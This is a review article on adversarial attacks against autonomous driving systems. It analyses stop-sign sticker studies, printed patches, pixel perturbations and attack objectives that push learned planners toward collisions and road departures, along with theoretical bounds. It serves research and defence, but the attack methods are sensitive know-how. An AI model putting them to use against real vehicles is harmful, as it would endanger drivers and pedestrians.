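# Do physical constraints limit adversarial attacks on autonomous planning and driving systems?

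## What makes an attack on a driving system physically realisable

An autonomous driving system turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Most such systems now use neural networks for at least part of that work. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a badly wrong output. They call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. It might cause a car to miss a stop sign or plan a path that leaves the road.

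An attack on a driving system is physically realisable if the adversary can carry it out by changing the world outside the vehicle, without access to its software or data. The adversary can print a pattern, place an object, drive another car or shine a light, and the camera then records the result from whatever distance and in whatever weather. Much of the research on adversarial examples instead studies digital attacks, which change the numbers a model receives, such as camera pixels, after the sensor has recorded them. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about how much danger remains when the attacker cannot edit those numbers directly.

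### The driving stack

Engineers usually divide a driving system into stages, together called the driving stack. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes four stages: sensing, perception, planning and control. Each stage uses the output of the one before it. Many systems add a prediction stage before planning.

| Stage | What it does | What an outsider can do to it |
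|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings | Shine light at a camera, or send false signals to a lidar or GPS receiver |
| Perception | Finds and labels lanes, signs, vehicles and people | Put a misleading pattern on a sign, a vehicle or the road |
| Prediction | Forecasts where other road users will go | Drive a second vehicle so that the forecast comes out wrong |
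| Planning | The planner chooses the path and speed the vehicle will follow | Place an obstacle so that the planner picks a poor path |
| Control | Converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands | Very little directly, since false commands require access to the car's internal network |

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that an error early in this chain can grow in later stages, because no human checks what one stage passes to the next. An error can also disappear along the way, as happened in some of the stop-sign experiments below.

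An end-to-end planner replaces most of the chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to a planned trajectory. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) describes how several recent ones work. A network converts the camera images into a map of features seen from above. The planner holds a fixed list of candidate trajectories, as many as 16,384 in the largest model tested. One or more learned scoring functions rate every candidate against the feature map, and the top-rated candidate becomes the plan without a separate geometric check. The list already contains many bad trajectories, so an attacker only needs to shift the scores enough for one of them to rank first. These were research models, though, and a manufacturer could add a check after the planner.

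### Pixels, patches, objects, cars and signals

A model $f$ receives an image $x$ whose correct output is $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, and must choose it from a feasible set, which contains every perturbation the attacker is allowed or able to make. Physical constraints help determine which perturbations are in this set.

Bouzidi and colleagues consider an attacker who edits the camera feed and can change each pixel value in the front camera's image by at most 8 levels out of 255, a limit meant to keep the changes too faint for a person to notice. This attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the camera and the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists one such attack, which intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it.

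The same study tests an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern confined to one surface and optimised to mislead a model. The attacker may choose any colour for each pixel of the patch, which covers half of the box around a nearby vehicle, but can change nothing outside it. This attacker can therefore change fewer pixels but can change each one far more, and neither feasible set contains the other. Software pasted the patch into recorded images, so no patch was printed.

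Placing an object gives the attacker control over shape and position as well as surface. An attacker can also drive a second vehicle that looks ordinary and misleads the system only through its motion. Spoofing sends false signals to the sensor. *AD$^2$* (2026) puts acoustic and electromagnetic interference with sensor hardware in a separate category from altered objects. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead separates attacks that require someone to walk up to the target and modify it from attacks that use light or shadow from a distance. All of these attacks are physically realisable, but the limits on them differ a good deal.

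### Five groups of constraints

Those limits fall into five groups: appearance, geometry, motion, time, and knowledge or access.

Appearance is the first constraint because it rules out most digital perturbations. A camera may not register a very faint change, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) worked on stop signs and added a penalty for unprintable colours to their optimisation. Instead of trying to make their stickers invisible, they shaped them to look like graffiti, which they expected people to ignore.

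Geometry covers size, position and viewing angle. A stop sign takes up a few pixels when the car is far away and many when it is near, and the viewing angle changes as the car approaches. The attacker can alter the face of the sign but not the trees behind it.

An attacker who uses a vehicle has to follow a dynamically feasible trajectory, meaning a motion that a real vehicle could perform within its limits of acceleration, steering and grip. A car that cuts in front of another can't jump sideways or stop instantly. Someone who edits a car's recorded positions faces no such limit unless the study imposes one. The victim car's dynamics also constrain attacks. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance at 30 mph at around 15 metres, so an attack that hides a sign has to keep it hidden until the car is closer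 than that.

Time constrains a physical attack because one fixed object must work over many frames. A patch on a parked van stays the same while the approaching car records dozens of images of it. A digital attacker can in principle compute a new perturbation for each image, but Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, too slow to keep up with a car's camera. An attacker can instead use a universal perturbation, a fixed one meant to work across many scenes or frames.

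The last group of limits concerns the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed a stop-sign poster using full knowledge of YOLO v2, a widely used object detector. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames, and Faster R-CNN, a detector not used in the design, missed it in 40.2%. Limited knowledge isn't strictly a physical limit, since a digital attacker may lack the weights too. But people who can't access a car's data usually can't access its weights either, and if an experiment removes both kinds of access at once, researchers can't tell which loss weakened the attack.

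### Searching inside the limits

The standard way to find a digital perturbation is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how to change each pixel to increase the error most, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. If a step takes the perturbation outside the budget, the method projects it back to the nearest allowed value. Bouzidi and colleagues used 20 steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 levels.

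A perturbation found this way suits one exact image, and it often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a remedy called expectation over transformations. Instead of optimising for a single image, the attacker optimises the average result over many randomly chosen views:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(\delta))\big]$$

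Here $L$ measures the attacker's success, and each $t$, drawn from a range $T$, is a distortion the pattern might undergo before it reaches the model, such as a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or a printer's colour error. The method simulates these physical constraints during the search, so the pattern it produces already works under the simulated versions.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method by 3D-printing a toy turtle with an optimised surface and photographing it 100 times from different viewpoints. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59. They found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. The method does not guarantee that the attack will work from views outside that range.

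### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion for success, and these criteria differ between studies. When testing their stickers, Eykholt and colleagues counted an image as a success only if the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted and had also read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. The second condition keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes from counting as successes.

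A looser criterion can count ordinary detector failures as successful attacks. Wang and colleagues printed adversarial stop signs from earlier papers and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They report a 71.2% success rate for one design against YOLO v2, which equals the plain average of the miss rates in their nine distance bands. In the five farthest bands, YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign either. The same average for the clean sign is about 66%, so in this case most of the "attack success" was the detector failing to find distant signs.

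Even an accurate rate of this kind describes a component-level effect, a wrong output from one model. A system-level effect is a wrong action by the whole vehicle, such as a collision, a lane departure or an unneeded stop. To test for system-level effects, Wang and colleagues fed their measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and drove it towards stop signs at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. None of the attacks they tested caused a violation, because the detectors still found the sign often enough before the braking point and the tracker kept a record of it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a main reason for testing attacks on moving hardware.

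### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

The argument over whether physical constraints protect cars from adversarial attacks began in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai et al., 2017). Lu and colleagues printed stop signs with perturbations from three standard digital methods and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 29% of the signs made with one of these methods and 65% of the clean signs. At a metre and a half, the rates were nearly equal, at 27% and 28%. They then drove a car with a camera on its windscreen towards larger printed signs. In one case, the detector mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a perturbation fools the detector only within a narrow range of distances, so a majority vote over frames would identify the sign correctly.

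The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections left to suppress, and none of the three attack methods was designed to account for a moving camera. The paper left open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints.

Two replies, both later revised, appeared within the month. One was the turtle. In the other, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign, which caused a classifier to classify it as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car moving at up to 20 mph. They had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before giving it to the classifier. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN, run on the same footage, detected the altered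 signs about as well as unaltered ones. The paper's explanation was that a classifier receives a neatly cropped sign, whereas a detector must draw its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, which shifts and rescales the pattern.

By December, three of the same four authors had built patterns that defeated both detectors, including on physical objects, though only with large changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The 2018 poster from Eykholt and colleagues then fooled a detector outdoors, as did a set of stickers, which worked in 63.5% of frames. It is less clear whether such patterns would make a car run a stop sign, because these tests covered distances of only up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), and a car doing 30 mph has to start braking from much farther away.

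### Three live views

Some researchers still hold that physical constraints remove most of the danger. Their best evidence is the zero violations in simulation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and that designers must already cope with missing signs, so an adversarial pattern adds little to what a vandal can do. This is persuasive for stop signs but less so for an attack that bends a planned path, because covering a sign with a bag doesn't have that effect.

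A middle view is that physical constraints weaken attacks but don't prevent them. The 2018 sticker attack fits this view well, since it made YOLO v2 miss the sign in 85% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors.

The remaining view is that constraints matter little once the attacker optimises within them. Wang and colleagues also found that when they redesigned the attacks around realistic sign sizes and the car's braking distance, the violation rate rose by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the rate started at zero. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a pattern wrapped around a vehicle succeeded in 54% of cases on average, against 7% for a digital attack on the same kind of model. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because only the digital attack had to stay within a tight limit on each pixel,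 but it does show that a physical attacker isn't always the weaker one.

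## What theory says about attacks under constraints

If a digital attacker can make every change to the image that a physical attacker can, then physical constraints only take options away, so they must weaken the attack. A comparison between a printed patch and a faint digital change doesn't meet that condition.

### Shrinking the feasible set

An attack is a search for the most harmful perturbation available. Let $L(\delta)$ be the attacker's loss, a number that rises as the planned path gets worse, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the feasible set. The attacker solves

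$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{P}} L(\delta).$$

Bouzidi and colleagues write both their digital attack and their patch attack in this form and change only $\mathcal{P}$. Now suppose that one feasible set $A$ lies inside a larger set $B$. The best perturbation in $A$ is also available to an attacker who can use all of $B$, so

$$\max_{\delta \in A} L(\delta) \le \max_{\delta \in B} L(\delta).$$

This holds for any model. If the best perturbation in $B$ also lies in $A$, the constraint does not weaken the attack.

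Banning unprintable colours shrinks the feasible set in this way, as does requiring one pattern to be used for every frame. An attacker with unlimited control of the camera feed could reproduce the image of any patch, so no patch can do better than that attacker. But most digital attackers in the literature are limited to faint changes, so neither their feasible set nor the patch attacker's contains the other. We therefore can't use the inequality to determine which attack is stronger, and a measured gap between them combines the effects of the physical constraints and the digital attacker's stealth limit.

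### How large a patch matches a faint change to the whole image

A linear model shows the tradeoff between an attack's area and its strength. An image has $d$ pixels with brightness $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model computes a score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The weight $w_i$ is the change in the score when pixel $i$ goes from black to white.

The whole-image attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The best choice is to brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon d \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. The patch attacker controls only $k$ pixels but can push each one all the way to black or white. If the mean usable change is $u$ and the weights under the patch have the same average size as elsewhere, the shift is $u k \bar{w}$. The two shifts are equal when

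$$\frac{k}{d} = \frac{\varepsilon}{u} = \frac{8/255}{0.5} \approx 6.3\%.$$

The value $u = 0.5$ holds if positive and negative weights are equally common and equally large, because a pixel of brightness $x$ can rise by $1 - x$ or fall by $x$, which average 0.5 for any $x$. In a front-camera image of 900 by 1,600 pixels, 6.3% of the area is a square about 300 pixels on a side.

The assumption about weights matters most. A model may depend heavily on the back of the car ahead and hardly at all on the sky. The break-even area moves a long way under modest changes:

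| Assumption | Share of the image the patch needs |
|---|---|
| Equal average weights, usable change 0.5 | 6.3% |
| Weights under the patch three times the average | 2.1% |
| Weights under the patch one third of the average | 18.8% |
| Equal weights, usable change cut to 0.25 by faded print or poor light | 12.5% |

The patch in the study by Bouzidi and colleagues spans half the height and half the width of the box around a vehicle, or a quarter of its area. It would cover 6.3% of the image only if the box filled about a quarter of the frame, which requires a very close or very large vehicle. Under the equal-weights assumption, most of those patches should therefore be weaker than the digital attack. The assumption of linearity is also less reliable for the patch, because a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model for small changes to its input, and a patch makes large ones.

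*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes how much larger the smallest successful perturbation to an image classifier's input becomes when the attacker can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions instead of all $d$. It measures a perturbation by its L2 size, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For a linear classifier, the factor is close to $\sqrt{d/m}$ with high probability. An attacker with 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as large, and one with 6.3% needs a perturbation about four times as large. This matches the linear example, where a patch that changes 6.3% of the pixels by 0.5 each has four times the L2 size of a change of 8/255 to every pixel.

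The result extends to neural networks if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues tested four trained networks, and the average factor they measured stayed within 10% of the prediction even when the attacker could use only 1% of the directions. With a single random direction, the attack amounts to random noise and the factor becomes $\sqrt{d}$, about 400 for one of their test images. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions is therefore still far more effective than random noise.

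This result doesn't apply directly to a patch. Random directions spread over the whole image, whereas a patch covers one area, which may affect the model's output a lot or hardly at all. The theory also doesn't limit how much a pixel can change. Real pixels can't go darker than black or brighter than white, so an attacker who needs a perturbation ten times as large may not be able to produce it.

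### The cost of one pattern for many frames

A fixed pattern can at best match one that changes with every frame. With $L_n$ for the loss in frame $n$ of $N$,

$$\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_n} L_n(\delta_n).$$

The linear model shows how wide this gap can be. A fixed pattern loses none of its effect if each pixel keeps the same weight from frame to frame. If the signs of the weights are unrelated between frames, a pixel change that helps the attack in one frame can hurt it in another, and only about 8% of the effect would remain over 100 frames. Successive frames of a van ahead are closely related, so the actual loss should fall between these extremes, but the model doesn't determine where.

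The same inequality applies when the angle or distance changes instead of the frame. Expectation over transformations finds the best compromise across those views, but it can't recover the effectiveness lost by compromising. The size of that loss also depends on which distortions the researchers include. Bouzidi and colleagues averaged only over geometric distortions (random rotations, shifts, shears and changes of scale), so their search did not account for errors of colour or lighting.

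Printing weakens the pattern after the attacker has chosen it. If the score is linear, random colour errors tend to average out over many pixels, but a general loss of contrast does not average out because it reduces the usable change at every pixel, as in the last row of the table.

### The decision margin of a planner

These results concern a score that moves smoothly, but the planners in *Off the Rails* make a discrete choice among scored trajectories. The decision margin is the gap between the chosen trajectory's score and that of a dangerous alternative:

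$$m = \ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{danger}}.$$

Suppose a planner scores the safe path 5.0 and the dangerous one 4.6. An attack that reduces this difference by 0.3 does not change the planner's choice, because the reduction must exceed 0.4 for the dangerous path to score higher.

A physical constraint therefore has an abrupt effect. If a digital attacker could shift the difference by 4 points, a constraint that cut the shift by three quarters would leave 1 point, and the planner would still choose the dangerous path. If the digital attacker could shift it by only 0.5 points, the same constraint would make the attack harmless. The loss of attack strength alone is not enough to predict how many collisions the constraint prevents.

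Bouzidi and colleagues argue that long candidate lists make these planners fragile, because an attacker only has to make the planner choose the dangerous trajectory that scores closest to the safe one. This is plausible, but a long list doesn't guarantee that any dangerous trajectory will score close. Many of the trajectories that score close to a safe one will be near-copies of it and equally safe. Fragility depends on how well the scoring functions separate safe trajectories from those that end in a collision.

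### What a Lipschitz bound can prove

In its appendix, *Off the Rails* tries to derive a theorem about vulnerability from the margin $m$. It uses the Lipschitz constant $K$ of the scoring function, which limits how steeply the function can change. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the output moves by at most $K r$. According to Theorem 2, any change $\Delta Z$ larger than $m/(2K)$ to the features, the internal map that the planner computes from its camera images, is enough to switch the planner to the dangerous trajectory.

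The inequality runs the other way. By the definition of $K$, the scores after the change, marked with a prime, satisfy

$$\ell'_{\text{safe}} \ge \ell_{\text{safe}} - K\|\Delta Z\|, \qquad \ell'_{\text{danger}} \le \ell_{\text{danger}} + K\|\Delta Z\|.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$m' \ge m - 2K\|\Delta Z\|.$$

The dangerous trajectory overtakes the safe one only if $m'$ falls below zero, which requires $\|\Delta Z\| > m/(2K)$. A change of this size is necessary but may not be sufficient. The published proof instead assumes that the dangerous score rises by at least $K\|\Delta Z\|$ and the safe score falls by at least as much. A Lipschitz constant sets only the maximum size of these changes, so it doesn't guarantee either one.

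For example, suppose the features are two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the planner gives the safe trajectory a score of $z_1$ and the dangerous one a score of $-z_1$. Both scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At $z_1 = 1$ the margin is 2, so the theorem's threshold is 1. Yet the attacker can change $z_2$ by 100, or raise $z_1$ by 100, and the planner still picks the safe trajectory. It switches only if $z_1$ falls by more than 1. The theorem would also be false if it claimed only that some perturbation just above the threshold will work, because a function can be steep elsewhere and flat near the current scene.

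Corollary 2 carries the same error into pixel space. If the image encoder has Lipschitz constant $K_e$, a pixel budget of $\varepsilon$ moves the features by at most $K_e\varepsilon$. The corollary states that the budget needed for a switch is at most $m_{\min}/(2KK_e)$, where $m_{\min}$ is the smallest margin to any dangerous candidate. The correct statement is that it is at least this large:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{switch}} \ge \frac{m_{\min}}{2KK_e}.$$

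Researchers use the inequality in this form to derive robustness guarantees. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used margins and Lipschitz constants to calculate a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that could deceive a network. A recent review, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), gives the guaranteed radius as the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}K$. The factor is $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 because $K$ here limits the joint change in all the outputs, rather than the change in each score separately.

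With the direction corrected, the formula gives the defender a guarantee, though often a weak one. If the margin is 1 and the combined constant $KK_e$ is 1,000 (both invented for illustration), the planner is safe against pixel changes of up to 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level. Bouzidi and colleagues remark that the constants of modern encoders are typically very large, and they take this as a sign of fragility. Large constants do make the guarantee nearly useless, but they don't show that an attack exists. The evidence that their planners are vulnerable comes from the collisions measured in their experiments, and the mistake in the theorem doesn't affect those results.

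The appendix's analysis of DiffusionDrive has a similar problem. This planner refines 20 preset trajectories by removing noise in two steps. Bouzidi and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far an attack can move the planner's path, then conclude that the deviation grows exponentially with the number of steps. But this doesn't follow, because the actual deviation could stay small while the bound grows.

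A guarantee also depends on how perturbation size is measured. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states its theorem for perturbations inside a specified norm ball, the set of all perturbations below a given size on a chosen measure. The pixel bound in *Off the Rails* uses the largest change to any single pixel. A proof of safety up to 8/255 on that measure would not cover a patch, which can change a pixel by the full range. Raising the limit to include the patch would require a proof against every possible image. A useful guarantee against patches has to limit the area changed and allow any colours within it.

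### From images to objects

Malware researchers face a similar difficulty and have formalized it more completely. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) distinguishes attacks on the numbers a model receives from attacks on the object that produces those numbers. A feature-space attack perturbs the feature vector $x$ by $\delta$. A problem-space attack applies a sequence of real changes $T$ to an object $z$ so that the model misjudges the altered object. A feature mapping $\varphi$ converts the object into its features, so $\varphi(z) = x$. For a car, the object is the road scene and the camera provides the mapping.

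Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints that any problem-space attack must meet. The last column below applies them to a patch on a vehicle.

| Constraint | In their attack on Android malware detectors | For a patch on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add code taken from harmless apps | Choose printable colours on one surface |
| Preserved semantics | The malware still does its job | The vehicle can still drive |
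| Plausibility | The result resembles a real, working app | The pattern passes for advertising or decoration |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The added code survives the removal of unused code | The pattern survives blur, resizing and image compression |

In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) list "absent artifacts" in place of the fourth constraint.

An attacker who has found an ideal feature change $\delta^*$ usually can't produce it exactly. Code that calls one function needs other code to support it, and that code changes further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, $\eta$, so the model receives

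$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

They compare $\eta$ to the projection step in projected gradient descent, because both move an unreachable point back into the feasible region. If $\delta^*$ was the strongest attack available in feature space, $\eta$ can only weaken it or leave it unchanged. If $\delta^*$ was a weak attack, $\eta$ could raise or lower the score. On the road, glare on a printed patch or the shadow of the panel holding it would count as side effects.

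Two of their theorems are relevant to driving. The first is that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that reflect what real objects can do. If no image that a real scene could produce would mislead a car's planner, no physical attack would work. A failed search for digital attacks within 8/255 doesn't rule out physical attacks, because a real patch produces images far outside that limit.

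The second theorem gives a sufficient condition for a real-world attack: a feature-space attack exists, and the attacker can produce any permitted feature change in the real world. An attacker who edits pixels directly has this control, unlike one limited to printed images. A corollary extends the result to attackers who have this control over only some features and can restrict their search to those. An adversarial patch roughly fits this case. An attacker who uses a second vehicle instead controls that vehicle's motion, within its physical limits.

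The closest case to driving that Pierazzi and colleagues analyse is a pair of printed eyeglass frames that other researchers designed to mislead face recognition. The pattern had to be printable and to work as the wearer's head turned, but it was not robust to certain lighting conditions or camera distances, both of which change continually when a patch is seen from a moving car.

Their own experiment shows that strict constraints do not always protect a system. They altered malicious Android apps that two detectors had correctly flagged, one of them hardened against such attacks. Every app they managed to build evaded the detector it targeted, though they excluded cases where their code-analysis software crashed. Attackers have unusual freedom with software, because the added code never has to run and there can be a lot of it. By contrast, an adversarial patch has a fixed area, and the rest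 of the scene also affects the model's output.

### How large is the loss?

The effect of a physical constraint on an attacker is the difference between the most harm the attacker can do without it and the most they can do with it. Theory shows that the constraint cannot increase the maximum harm if every attack it allows is also possible without it. The size of the difference depends on the planner and the scene. To calculate it, one would need to know how the planner weighs the pixels under the patch, how those weights change as the car moves, and how close the planner is to choosing each dangerous trajectory.

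Experiments don't measure the two optima directly either. Finding an attack shows only that the optimum is at least that high, and a better search might find a stronger attack. Bouzidi and colleagues prove a convergence result for their fixed perturbations, but it concerns points where small adjustments no longer help, and a much stronger attack may exist elsewhere in the feasible set. The guarantees above are too loose to provide a useful upper limit to compare with the attacks found so far.

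In one of their results, a single perturbation for all frames cut the driving score of the planner GTRS-DP by 75.6%, while perturbations optimised separately for each frame cut it by 73.8%. The separate perturbations could all have been identical to the fixed one, so the best possible set would lower the score at least as much. Either the search missed better perturbations or the loss it maximised was an imperfect proxy for the driving score. The separate perturbations did cause collisions in more scenarios, 54.1% compared with 44.7% for the fixed one.

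## Pixel and patch attacks on the same learned planners

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four planners with faint pixel changes and, separately, with a patch, using the same objective and scoring for both. The pixel attack raised collision rates by 18 to 39 percentage points, and the patch raised them by 1 to 12. Physical constraints probably explain some of that gap, but the search for the patch was also much shorter, and the two attacks ran on different sets of scenes.

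### Four planners on recorded drives

The planners differ mainly in how they score their candidate trajectories. DiffusionDrive scores its 20 candidates with a single learned function. GTRS-DP also uses a single function, trained to imitate recorded driving, to score its 4,096 candidates. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense score 8,192 and 16,384 candidates, respectively, by combining the imitation score with learned predictions of collisions, road departures, progress and a few other factors.

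The test scenes come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from drives recorded in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The main experiments used about half of the 136 driving logs in its test set, where each log is a sequence of scenes from one drive. For each scene, the planner receives images from three cameras and returns one trajectory. A simulator then moves a simplified car along that trajectory and checks whether it hits anything or leaves the road.

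This evaluation is open-loop by the usual definition, though Bouzidi and colleagues call it closed-loop. The images come from a recording, so the planner's choices don't affect the images it receives next. A planner in a moving car would make a new plan within a fraction of a second and might recover from one bad choice, but an attacker who controls the camera feed could corrupt the next image too.

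The driving score for a scene is a product:

$$\text{score} = C \times D \times (\text{weighted sum of progress, time to collision, comfort and direction})$$

$C$ is 0 if the car causes a collision, and $D$ is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Causing a collision therefore reduces the whole score to zero, while an uncomfortable stop only lowers it.

### An objective built from bad driving

The attack maximises a weighted sum of three measures of bad driving. Let $x_t$ be how far forward the plan has moved by step $t$ of $T$, $y_t$ how far sideways, and $\Delta_t$ the distance covered in that step. The constants $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set the balance within each term.

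$$L_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|$$

$$L_{\text{sideways}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|$$

$$L_{\text{braking}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda \sum_t (\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2$$

The first rewards a plan that goes far and straight ahead. The second rewards drifting to one side, and the third rewards short, uneven steps like those produced by sudden braking.

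None of these terms contains the position of another road user. The search pushes the plan forward or sideways, and a collision follows if something is in the way. The first and third terms also conflict, since the first rewards distance and the third penalises it. In a test on a small set of scenes (79, judging by the percentages), dropping the braking term raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense from 48.7% to 57.0%, so the published attack is not the strongest collision attack this method can produce. Dropping the sideways term mattered most for road departures, reducing DiffusionDrive's rate from 40.5% of scenes to 3.8%.

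A tiny change to the image usually leaves the same trajectory with the highest score, so the attack can't use the planner's final choice to guide its search. Instead, it treats the plan as an average of all the candidate trajectories, weighted by score. For the GTRS planners, the appendix describes weights based only on the imitation score. If the attack ran this way, its search ignored the collision and road-edge predictions in GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense. This may partly explain why GTRS-Dense held up best of the four planners against the pixel attack.

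### The pixel attack

Here a white-box attacker perturbs the front camera's image separately for each scene, within the 8-level limit. GTRS-DP did worst, with plans that collided in 50.7% of scenes and left the drivable area in 60.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the top of its range of collision rates, apparently because it included an off-road rate by mistake.

Bouzidi and colleagues compared their objective with three others under the same pixel limit. One maximises the planner's training error, and another distorts the features that the planner extracts from the image. The third, DP-Attacker, comes from research on robot arms and maximises the error in the planner's noise-removal steps. On DiffusionDrive, which collided in 1.0% of clean scenes, these three produced collision rates of 9.1%, 1.0% and 21.0% respectively, and the new objective produced 38.4%. On GTRS-Dense, none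 of the three raised the collision rate above its clean level of about 8%, while the new objective raised it to 25.8%.

GTRS-Dense would have seemed robust to anyone who tested it with only the older attacks. The same caution applies to the patch results below, which all come from one search method.

Running the attack for more steps raised the collision rate more than loosening the pixel limit did. On a small set of scenes, the standard 20-step attack made GTRS-Aug collide in 50.6% of cases with a limit of 8 levels and in 54.4% with a limit of either 16 or 32. With the limit still at 8 levels, taking 50 steps raised the rate to 60.8%, so the standard attack had not found the strongest perturbation within that limit.

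The choice of camera mattered much more for the GTRS planners than for DiffusionDrive. In a further test on what seem to be ten logs, editing only the left or only the right camera raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate by about 40 points, compared with 43 for the front camera, even though each side view fills only about a quarter of the panorama that the planner receives. On the GTRS planners, editing a side camera raised the rate by 4 to 11 points, and editing the front camera raised it by 26 to 39. How much an attacker loses by controlling only part of the view seems to depend on the planner. DiffusionDrive is also the planner that the patch hurt most.

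### The patch attack

The patch started as a square of random colours. For each scene, software found the nearest suitable vehicle between 5 and 10 metres ahead, resized the patch in proportion, and pasted it over the vehicle's middle. The pasted patch always faces the camera squarely and has no glare, shadow or dirt on it. The simulation captures the limits on the patch's size and position, but leaves out most of what happens to a printed pattern outdoors.

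It also gives the attacker advantages a real one wouldn't have. The software always puts the patch on the nearest vehicle, so the patch can jump from one vehicle to another during a drive. A real attacker would need to put the same pattern on every vehicle that might come close, or stay in front of the target. The patch is also scaled to the vehicle's size, so a bus carries a larger one than a hatchback.

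According to the appendix, Bouzidi and colleagues made a separate patch for each driving log, although the main text describes a single patch for all scenes. They optimised each patch on the suitable scenes in its log and then scored it on those same scenes. To do the same, an attacker would have to know in advance what the car's camera was going to record. The results are evidence that harmful patches exist for many of these drives, but they don't show whether a patch would work on a drive the attacker hadn't seen.

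The table gives collision rates before and after each attack, with the rise in percentage points.

| Planner | Pixel attack | Rise | Optimised patch | Rise | Rise with a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 37.4 | 1.3% → 13.6% | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 39.4 | 9.3% → 10.7% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 35.5 | 2.6% → 9.1% | 6.5 | 0.0 |
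| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 17.9 | 0.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 | 0.0 |

The starting rates differ between the two attacks because the patch has to be placed on a vehicle, so the patch experiment dropped every scene without a suitable one nearby. The remaining scenes were much easier for GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense. The table therefore compares each attack with its own baseline, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. A plan that surges forward is more likely to cause a collision when a car is close ahead, so dropping the other scenes may well have favoured the patch. Running the pixel attack on the same scenes would have removed the doubt, but the paper reports no such test.

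The random patches are the most useful control in the study because they cover the same part of the same vehicles as the optimised patches. They barely changed the collision rates, so the harm done by the optimised patches comes from their pattern, not from hiding part of a car. For GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense, though, the optimised patches caused only one or two extra collisions per hundred scenes.

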